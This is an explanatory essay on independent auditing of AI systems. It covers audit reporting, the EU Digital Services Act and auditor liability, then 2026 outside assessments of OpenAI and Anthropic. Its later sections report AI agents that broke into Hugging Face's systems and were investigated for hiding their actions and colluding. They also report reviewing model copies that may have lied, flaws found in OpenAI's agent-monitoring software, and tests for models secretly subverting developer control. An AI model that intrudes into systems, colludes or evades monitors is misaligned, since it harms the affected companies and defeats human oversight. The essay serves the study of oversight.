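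Kalkar and colleagues want the report to connect each conclusion to its evidence and to explain any conflicting results. For each serious fault, the auditor would also state what evidence would show that it had been fixed. This is useful because the developer could otherwise announce a fix before anyone had agreed how to check it.

### An update in April

A month after the audit, the developer releases version 3.1, which writes better code and can run the programs it writes. Under the report's terms, the conclusion about attack software lapses that day. The developer's website still describes the assistant as "independently audited", but the audited version is no longer sold. A customer who signs a contract in May has no evidence about how often version 3.1 gives way.

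The report's other findings stay valid for longer. If the auditor also found that a named manager must approve every release, that is probably still true in April. A finding that the developer ran all its promised tests on version 3.0 can't become false, but it doesn't show whether the developer tested version 3.1. Each finding therefore needs its own conditions for when it lapses.

The auditor can check the updated system without starting again. It could rerun the 3,000 attempts automatically, have its testers spend a few days on the new ability to run programs, and publish a short supplement. The contract or the law should require the developer to report updates so that the auditor knows about them.

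Readers also need an easy way to find out that a conclusion has lapsed, just as web browsers warn users when a site's security certificate has expired. An auditor could keep a public register that lists each conclusion as current, lapsed or under review, and the developer's website could link to it. The conditions shouldn't be so strict that correcting a spelling mistake cancels the audit, or customers would soon start ignoring the register. The six-month limit covers cases where the developer changes nothing but hackers discover a new way to get past the filter.

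### When the evidence is missing

If auditors may report only "breach" or "no breach", and must have proof to report a breach, a developer with something to hide would do best to withhold that proof.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 developers keep a certain promise and 300 break it. The 300 all refuse to hand over the logs that would expose them. The auditors find no proof against anyone, so they issue 1,000 clean reports. The chance that a developer with a clean report kept its promise is still only 70 per cent, the same as without an audit.

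The result changes if auditors can also report "insufficient evidence". Suppose 35 of the sound developers also refuse to show their logs, for good reasons such as a contract with a customer. If auditors who see the logs make no mistakes, the other 665 sound developers get clean reports, and no one else does. The remaining 335 developers get a report of insufficient evidence. About 90 per cent of them broke the promise, so readers would be right to treat that report as a warning. The 35 sound developers would then have a strong reason to find a way to show the auditor their logs.

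Kalkar and colleagues call a "well-supported" finding of insufficient evidence a valid outcome, and want reports to separate what passed, what failed and what the auditor could not assess. The support matters because a timid auditor could otherwise use this finding to avoid giving bad news. The auditor should list what it asked for, why the developer refused, and what question the missing evidence would have settled. It should also distinguish a developer that refused to share its logs from one that never kept any.

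A finding that the auditor couldn't assess a claim is useful only if the people who receive it don't treat it as a pass. In the United States, a listed company's accounts don't satisfy the rules if the auditor has declined to give an opinion on them. A government department buying an AI system could likewise refuse bids that depend on claims an auditor couldn't assess.

### The expectations gap

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The inspection company Bureau Veritas had audited factory space there for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. Its audits covered working conditions but not the structure of the building. Many people would have assumed that a factory audit covered structural safety.

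The expectations gap is accountants' term for the difference between what readers think an audit promises and what the auditor claims. Porter's 1993 study of New Zealand, *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap*, divided it into three parts. About a third of the gap came from readers expecting more than any auditor could deliver, such as a guarantee against fraud. About half came from reasonable expectations that no standard required auditors to meet. The rest came from auditors failing to do what the standards already required.

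The three parts of the gap need different remedies, so it is a mistake to blame all of it on naive readers. Readers can reasonably expect an audit of "the company's safety" to cover a powerful model that only the company's own staff use, and a standard could require that. It would be unreasonable to expect the auditor of the chat assistant to guarantee that nobody will ever misuse it.

AI evaluators already warn about the limits of their work. Alex Mallen works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI. He told the broadcaster NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure that results show much beyond the settings in which the evaluators tested the model. A customer who sees the words "independently tested" on a website may not know about that warning.

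Michael Power, an accounting scholar who described audit as a ritual, argued that auditors and the organizations that hire them may both benefit from the gap. An auditor can charge for the confidence readers feel while accepting responsibility only for the narrower claim in the small print. A company or government that orders an audit can cite it as proof that it acted, and can blame the auditor if something goes wrong. Readers also benefit a little, since they can stop worrying without studying the subject.

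If Power is right, more careful small print won't close the gap, because neither the auditor nor the client has much reason to draw attention to it. A standard front page, with wording that neither controls, would do more to close the gap. For the chat assistant, the page might state that the auditor tested one version for three weeks, did not see customers' conversations and did not judge whether the developer's rule was strict enough.

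### How much to publish

Publishing the full report gives readers the most information. Other experts can check the auditor's reasoning, and customers can look for the finding that matters to them. But a full report on the chat assistant might describe the prompts that came closest to defeating the filter, which would help criminals more than customers.

The usual compromise is to publish a summary. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to publish summaries of their annual audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Summaries are safer and easier to read, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers and evaluators may disagree about what to include, which can delay publication or remove important context. It adds that readers of a detailed report can tell well-supported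 conclusions from tentative ones.

Some agreements also contain an exit clause that lets the developer keep adverse findings from the public, who might then learn only that a review took place. Such a clause may persuade a nervous developer to take part, but it makes the published results look better than the full set of results. If 784 of 1,000 audits produce favourable results and every developer with a bad result uses its exit clause, the public will read 784 favourable reports and no unfavourable ones.

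Four developers gave METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, private information for its Frontier Risk Report without requiring approval of the text. METR still removed some supporting context without publicly marking each omission, as Charnock and colleagues note. An auditor can warn readers of an omission while revealing very little, with a note such as "We removed two paragraphs about the design of the filter."

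Kalkar and colleagues propose a tiered system for independent verification organizations (IVOs), in which different readers receive different versions.

| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| The company and the body that oversees IVOs; also a regulator or court if the company must correct something | The full report and record |
| Arbitrators and expert panels that settle disputes | The parts relevant to the dispute |
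| The developer of a model and a company that uses it, when the audit covers both | Findings on its own system, without the other's secrets |
| Standards bodies, certifiers and policymakers | Anonymous results from many audits combined |
| The public | A standard statement of what the IVO examined, the overall result and its limitations |

Tiered access weakens the argument that a report must be either public or secret. For example, a bank that uses the chat assistant could learn how the assistant behaves with bank customers without seeing how the developer built the filter. An oversight body would always have the full text, so the developer couldn't hide a serious fault from it by claiming confidentiality.

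People whom an attack might harm are in the bottom tier, and they depend on the oversight body to act on what it reads. A short public statement is therefore enough only if its overall result can't hide a serious fault. The oversight body should be able to add a fault that the statement omits, even if the developer objects.

### Audits of online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act already combines public reports with a duty to respond to them. It has special rules for the largest online platforms and search engines. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, describes the test as whether 10 per cent of the EU's population visits the service each month. The list includes services run by Meta, Google, TikTok and Temu. Article 37 of the Act sets up a yearly cycle:

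1. The platform hires an independent auditor at its own expense to check whether it met its duties under the Act.
2. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and gives an overall opinion on the same scale.
3. If the overall opinion isn't positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable.
4. The platform has one month to adopt an implementation report. It must set out how it will follow the recommendations, or justify its refusal and describe what it will do instead.
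5. Within three months of receiving the audit, the platform publishes both reports. It can remove confidential passages, but it must send complete versions to the European Commission and its national regulator and give reasons for the removals.

The Act requires an auditor who can't examine something, or can't reach an opinion, to explain why in the report. The fourth step makes it awkward for a platform to ignore a criticism.

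Under the Commission's detailed rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that met 49 duties out of 50 gets the same overall opinion as one that met none. This prevents a platform from hiding one serious failure behind many small successes, but readers who want to compare platforms have to read the individual conclusions.

The first 19 services on the list had to comply from August 2023 and published their first audits in late 2024, and new rounds have followed each year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the documents as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Its publisher, Tech Policy Press, built an AI search tool to help people find the relevant passages. Few parents will get through the part on protecting children if specialist journalists need software to read an audit.

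The Act also has weaknesses in its criteria and timing. Platforms must reduce serious risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, and two competent auditors could easily apply that phrase differently. By the time a report appears, the earliest conduct it covers may be more than a year old. That delay is long even for a social network, and an AI developer might have replaced its model several times in that period.

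The audits carry no penalty, but the Commission can impose one after its own investigation, as it did with the shopping platform Temu. It opened that investigation in October 2024, before Temu's first audit was due, and in May 2026 fined the company €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes further preliminary findings from November that Temu required safety test reports for only a very small share of products and often failed to check the ones it did require. The Commission also preliminarily found that Temu punished individual shops instead of the traders behind them, so a trader who lost one shop could keep selling through another.

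Temu can still contest these findings. If the Commission confirms them, it could fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*. In October the Commission had accepted Temu's plan to remedy some of its violations and given it four months to carry it out. An independent auditor must check that Temu does so, and the Commission will then decide whether the changes reduce the risk to consumers. This is a good use of an audit, because the auditor has a definite plan to check and the Commission can act on the result.

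The Act will soon apply to ChatGPT as well. Peers notes that the Commission added the product to the list in August 2026, as a very large search engine. ChatGPT's first audit will cover the Act's duties, so it won't necessarily test whether the model can write attack software.

### What follows a bad report

Consequences affect how companies behave before the auditor arrives. Suppose a developer would save $2 million by skipping tests that it promised to run. If the auditor has an 80 per cent chance of discovering this and a 90 per cent chance of reporting what it discovers, the developer's chance of exposure is 72 per cent. The penalty would have to exceed about $2.8 million for the developer to expect to lose money by skipping the tests. If the auditor reported only 30 per cent of what it discovered, the penalty would have to exceed about $8.3 million. If exposure costs the developer nothing,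 even a perfect auditor gives it no financial reason to run the tests.

A required repair is often more useful to the public than a fine. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the company correct the fault or dispute it with reasons, and send a record to the IVO and its overseer. The IVO would then test the repair and check that it hadn't broken something else. A panel of other qualified IVOs would consider technical disputes, and anything unresolved would remain visible in the record.

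Facebook's civil rights audit had no such procedure. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, from the German Marshall Fund, a research institute in Washington, recounts how the company commissioned the audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The auditors criticised their client in an 89-page final report in July 2020, which described some decisions to leave up posts by President Trump as significant setbacks for civil rights. Rashad Robinson of the campaign group Color of Change called the audit "a road map without a vehicle". Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of the proposals but not all of them, and nobody could make the company go further.

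Evidence from frontier AI points the same way. The Belfer Center's November 2026 study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations since March 2023. Of the 1,120 findings, the researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. For 154 of 179 findings that met their test for significant risk, or 86 per cent, the company had published no specific and proportionate response. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

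The study counts a response only if the company publicly describes a specific change, such as a new safeguard, and attributes it to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a fault would count as not responding, so the 86 per cent figure probably overstates how often developers ignore a warning. It is still a fair measure of how often outsiders could not tell whether a developer had acted. Customers can't rely on a repair that nobody announced, and auditors can't check that it worked.

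The Belfer Center study concludes that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, like those in food, transport and finance, could make companies act more consistently. Voluntary audits could include some of these procedures. A contract might give the developer 30 days to respond to each serious finding and let the auditor publish the response or report that there was none. But only a regulator or a court could order the developer to withdraw an unsafe model.

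### Liability and legal protection

Auditors may also face consequences when they wrongly reassure people, but the law often limits who can sue them. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on an accounting firm's careless audit of an insolvent rubber importer. New York's highest court held that the firm could be liable to the lender for fraud but not for ordinary negligence, because the lender wasn't its client. The court feared that otherwise one mistake could expose an auditor to unlimited claims from strangers. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords likewise ruled against an investor who had bought shares relying on a company's audited accounts.

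Victims who never read the report have an even weaker case. After the Rana Plaza disaster, survivors and families sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Ontario. A judge dismissed the case in 2017, partly because he found that the companies owed the workers no duty of care, and an appeal court upheld the decision the next year. Someone harmed by a cyberattack that an AI model made possible would face similar arguments if they sued the model's auditor.

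Some courts have been more willing to hold certifiers responsible. In the breast implant case, the EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits or inspect devices, but had to be alert to signs that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. An auditor's liability therefore depends heavily on what the standard requires, and a vague standard makes negligence hard to prove.

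Unlimited liability would also do harm. A firm that earns $500,000 from an audit can't insure itself against $10 billion in damage, so competent firms would stay away or write reports so full of disclaimers that nobody could use them. Capping liability at some multiple of the fee, except in cases of deliberate deception, would still give auditors a financial reason to be careful. It would also leave victims better off than the near-total immunity in the Great American AI Act.

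Legal protection for audited companies can also create a market for lenient audits. Suppose a developer expects to lose $30 million in lawsuits, and a favourable audit would be a complete defence. If a strict auditor has a 50 per cent chance of passing the developer and a lenient one has a 90 per cent chance, hiring the lenient auditor is worth an extra $12 million, far more than any likely difference in fees.

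There is a case for giving audited companies some legal protection. Employers in New York worried that a published hiring audit could help someone sue them, and a developer may refuse to let an auditor in if every criticism could appear in court. Letting a company use the audit as evidence, as Connecticut's pilot does, is safer than giving the company immunity, because the other side can still challenge the audit. The protection should end when the audit's conclusion lapses, and it shouldn't cover anything the company concealed from the auditor. Under those limits, the developer of the chat assistant couldn't use its March report to defend itself over an attack that version 3.1 made possible.

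### Audit-washing

GMF uses the term "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that let a company claim credit without doing the work. The term comes from "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate what they do for the environment. A bad audit can be worse than none because it may excuse harm instead of exposing it.

When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a case with a company over privacy violations, it often requires an outside assessment of the company's privacy programme. The assessor compares the programme with the company's own goals instead of an outside standard. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the same period, including in cases that suggested it had broken wiretapping laws. The assessor may have judged Google correctly against its own goals, but that did not show whether Google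 respected users' privacy.

Not every audit that changes nothing is audit-washing. The auditors of Facebook's civil rights record criticised the company in public, and readers learned something true about it from their report. The failure came afterwards. Calling both cases audit-washing would hide that the Google assessment needed better criteria, while the Facebook audit needed someone with the power to require changes.

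*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. It cites New York's hiring law, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The paper also warns about capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Such moats are rules that established companies can easily meet but new rivals can't.

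Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the paper and used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, made the point more bluntly in an interview that month. She said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and cited the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation.

In 2018, *Gender Shades* reported the error rates of face recognition products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Raji and Buolamwini retested them for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies had released new versions, with errors on darker-skinned women down by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test hadn't named, still misclassified 31 and 22.5 per cent of these women respectively. The researchers had no power over any of the companies, so publicity probably accounted for much of the improvement.

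But those conditions were unusually favourable. The test gave each company a clear number, customers could compare the products, and the companies could fix the fault without giving up anything valuable. A developer can't respond so easily to a finding that its profitable model is too dangerous to sell. In Gujarat, too, honest audits cut pollution mostly at the plants at greatest risk of punishment by the regulator. Bogen's claim is therefore most convincing where a repair is expensive and the people at risk aren't the company's customers, as is true of many of the worst risks from frontier AI.

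## Outside assessment of frontier AI companies in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Over the next four months, OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, promised assessors much wider access and signed agreements with four organisations. Anthropic made a similar promise and brought in a team from the consulting firm Accenture. No law required any of this, so the companies and the assessors negotiated the terms.

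### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is a useful example because it is finished and the investigators described their terms in detail. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another non-profit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, presents the results.

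The investigation covered seven questions. Three were about basic facts, such as which models took part and what instructions they had. The other four were about the sequence of events, how far the agents worked together, what reasons they gave and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company's handling of the incident and its plans to prevent another were also out of scope, so the investigation could not establish whether OpenAI had responded well.

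Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened. He argued in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure probably mattered more for judging the incident's severity.

OpenAI first invited the team for one two-day visit, then for two more. The team could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler and broader search, which brought the total to about 1,300.

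OpenAI, the auditee, had supplied the list, so the team needed to check it for omissions. It drew 100 messages at random from a separate record of the agents' communications and tried to trace each one to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This was a good test of completeness, but because OpenAI had supplied both sets of records, it was better at catching careless omissions than deliberate ones.

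Three people could not read so much material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and a transcript of two million tokens (roughly 1.5 million words) would take a person about 100 hours to read. The team therefore gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. These copies made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some of the copies had lied.

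More time would have helped the team. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, said the team's view of the incident changed a lot over the six days and that it learned some of the most important things on the last day. A report written after the original two days would probably have misled readers.

METR took no payment, as is its usual policy, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. That is within the estimated cost of an entire audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level. METR could probably have found the money elsewhere. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

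METR depends more on OpenAI's permission than on its money. Wijk and colleagues explained in a footnote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they had worried their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their main conclusions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's register of AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that other evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

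OpenAI agreed from the start that the team could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private one. In return, the team could state on the first page whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention. The team reported that OpenAI had not. Readers therefore knew roughly how much to trust the public version, which they cannot tell from most redacted reports.

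### The September promises

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same commitment that day and used the phrase "employee-like access". An employee who studies model safety can usually search the company's code, read internal discussions and ask a colleague about something odd without first agreeing on a list of questions.

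The White House accord of 29 September asked for less. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and prevent them from hacking into systems
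2. an internal team that checks those controls and sees that any faults are fixed
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended"
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet and write the standards themselves.

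The words "as intended" matter most to an auditor. If a company intended its monitoring software to catch half of all dangerous actions, an honest assessor would have to report that software that caught half was working as intended. The privacy assessments that compared Google with its own goals had the same weakness. The fourth layer is better designed because it requires someone to act on a bad report, though the directors on the committee still owe their duties to the company.

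In September, Anthropic announced its first arrangement, under which staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic, test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said it would pay for the work directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". It acknowledged that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. METR and other non-profits were discussing trials at Anthropic that the non-profits would fund themselves.

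### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the announcement and Apollo's terms at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (six people for four months) | Whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; test results; monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports, after redaction |
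| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during that run, with records of its training, tests and monitoring | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, researchers | Findings, after redaction, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
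| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. OpenAI chose the training run, though METR can choose what to look for in it. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not yet agreed on its scope.

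METR's usual policy is to take no payment from a developer for this kind of work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each assessor's task but does not mention fees, and it is unclear whether OpenAI pays the other three. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of those three, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. By refusing, Goodfire showed that it values its independence, but readers of its findings should know about the offer.

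Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. The same rule applies to redactions, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These terms are useful only if Apollo can tell why OpenAI has withheld something. The agreement would be stronger with an outside arbitrator.

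A separate rule covers information from staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from gossip and faulty memories. Readers can learn that the company declined to confirm something, but they have to guess what the engineer said.

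The agreements give assessors much less access than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

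METR had said in October that it wanted access to code and infrastructure for experiments on unreleased models, comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. For investigations of incidents, The Decoder lists further requests, such as running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the November assessment is narrower than METR's proposal, which was for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour.

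### Whether staff can speak freely

Outside assessors who do not know where to look depend on employees to guide them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the people who investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI disputed the former employees' account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

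The two accounts may describe the same conduct, because talking to an assessor could also break a confidentiality rule. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rule was reasonable or whether OpenAI applied it fairly. The dismissals can discourage other employees from speaking, whichever account is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders.

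Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who wants to tell Apollo that a manager took a shortcut would therefore have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge.

An invented example shows how a list of approved staff and a climate of fear can together keep information from an assessor. Suppose 300 people work on a model and ten of them know that an important test went badly. If OpenAI approves 30 of the 300 without knowing who the ten are, the chance that the list includes at least one of them is about 66 per cent. If each of the ten has only an even chance of speaking up when asked, the chance that the assessor hears about the test falls to about 40 per cent. It falls to zero if the company knows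 who the ten are and leaves them off the list.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies fear assessors could pass secrets to competitors. A confidentiality agreement covers that risk without restricting whom the assessor meets. OpenAI could also publish a list of subjects that any employee may discuss with an assessor without risking dismissal. It would also need to let the assessor withhold the employee's name from the company.

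### The verdict, condition by condition

The verdicts below apply to OpenAI's November agreements, whose terms are the best known.

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Partly met | A court can hold OpenAI responsible for harm, but nobody could compel these assessments. Illinois SB 315 will require audits from 2028 |
| Definite criteria | Partly met | Apollo has four claims to test, with no announced pass mark. The other three have no stated claims to pass or fail |
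| Verifiable subject matter | Partly met | Logs and training records can show what a model did, but no test covers every situation it may meet |
| Access | Partly met | Assessors can study unreleased models and training data. They cannot read internal messages or freely choose whom to interview |
| Independence | Not met | OpenAI chose the assessors and has to agree to each scope, and all four need its permission to return |
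| Competence | Partly met | METR has found faults that OpenAI missed, but its staff are few and had to rely on error-prone AI help in August |
| Supervision of assessors | Not met | No authority approves them or inspects their work. California's criteria under SB 813 are not due until 2028 |
| Reporting | Partly met | Assessors can publish conclusions, but OpenAI can remove much of the evidence behind them |
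| Consequences | Not known | OpenAI has fixed faults after earlier assessments, but it is unclear whether a bad finding would delay a release |

Anthropic's work with Accenture also fails on independence, because Anthropic chose the firm and pays it. In October, CNBC reported that the industry had not settled what access evaluators would have or how they would report. For Anthropic, access, reporting and the consequences of a bad finding are best marked "not known".

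Most of this work is assessment without set criteria. The August investigation established what had happened but did not compare OpenAI's conduct with a standard. METR's new project is an open-ended search for misbehaviour, which is valuable partly because it looks for things nobody has defined yet. Transluce's role is closer to that of an auditor who reviews a company's internal checks, but it has no agreed measure of how thorough alignment tests should be. Goodfire's work is like specialist consultancy, since OpenAI's researchers will use it to correct their models.

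Apollo's project is the closest to an audit. One of the four claims is that models have not attempted subversion, or tried to undermine their developers' control, during internal use. A single clear attempt in the logs would disprove it. Another is that "strong evaluations" do not provoke subversion, but competent assessors could easily disagree about which evaluations are strong. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers recommendations that could help settle such questions, though OpenAI should not have the final say on them because it is the company being assessed.

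Pass marks would be hard to set for behaviour of this kind. In *How we measure alignment*, published in December, OpenAI accepts that it cannot put a model in every possible environment, so it relies on proxies. It describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave better when they know someone is watching. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models, but they did not reliably measure how often a model would misbehave. An auditor could use them to report that a new model is better than the last one, but would have trouble certifying that it is safe enough.

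OpenAI's published safety commitments would be much easier to audit, but thezvi notes that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether the company follows them. Auditing them would be the natural place to start, since it would require little new science and the accord already calls for something similar.

### A first stage, or the company's terms

The case for the arrangements is that they are better than anything OpenAI allowed before. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) lists earlier outside tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models that lasted from less than a week to two weeks, while Apollo will have four months. Publication terms have improved too. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's testing of an open-weight model, it needed the company's approval to publish its account. Apollo can now publish unfavourable conclusions and explain what readers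 lose because of the redactions.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each embedded a researcher at OpenAI to examine the software the company uses to monitor its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to the summary they released on 22 October. The researchers worked with an escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. These precautions weaken the argument for withholding sensitive code.

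No other embedded assessment at OpenAI seems to have led to published findings by December. If Apollo started on the day of the announcement, its four months would end in mid-March 2027.

Critics say that OpenAI decides how independent its assessments are. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the research teams, and that each assessor has different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article's objection is based on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluation on the companies' terms could become normal and narrow people's idea of what independent evaluation is for.

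More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter in September calling for developers to admit several outside groups, each with the same access as the developer's own safety staff. They also wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. OpenAI's programme clearly meets only the request for several groups.

OpenAI's own reasons for using outsiders support the critics. In a November 2025 post about external testing, OpenAI described it as protection against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one expects. An assessor who may examine only the models, claims and periods that the company selected can correct errors within that selection, but not a bad selection. In August, the team got better evidence because OpenAI agreed to expand the data available to them after the first visits, which the team could have insisted on under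 a stronger contract.

The arrangements are a reasonable pilot, and rejecting them because they are not audits would be a mistake. The danger is that OpenAI and its customers will treat them as fulfilling Altman's promise, which Korbak called an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to withdraw quietly. The company presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, which asked only for assessments of its controls, and it may be keeping those narrower commitments.

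OpenAI's next contracts will be better evidence of its intentions than its announcements are. OpenAI and Transluce both want a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover more models and include information about how test results affect release decisions. That would begin to show whether a bad result changes what OpenAI does.

OpenAI could also let METR and Redwood finish their work from the summer. They gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but they had not checked the patches when they published the summary.
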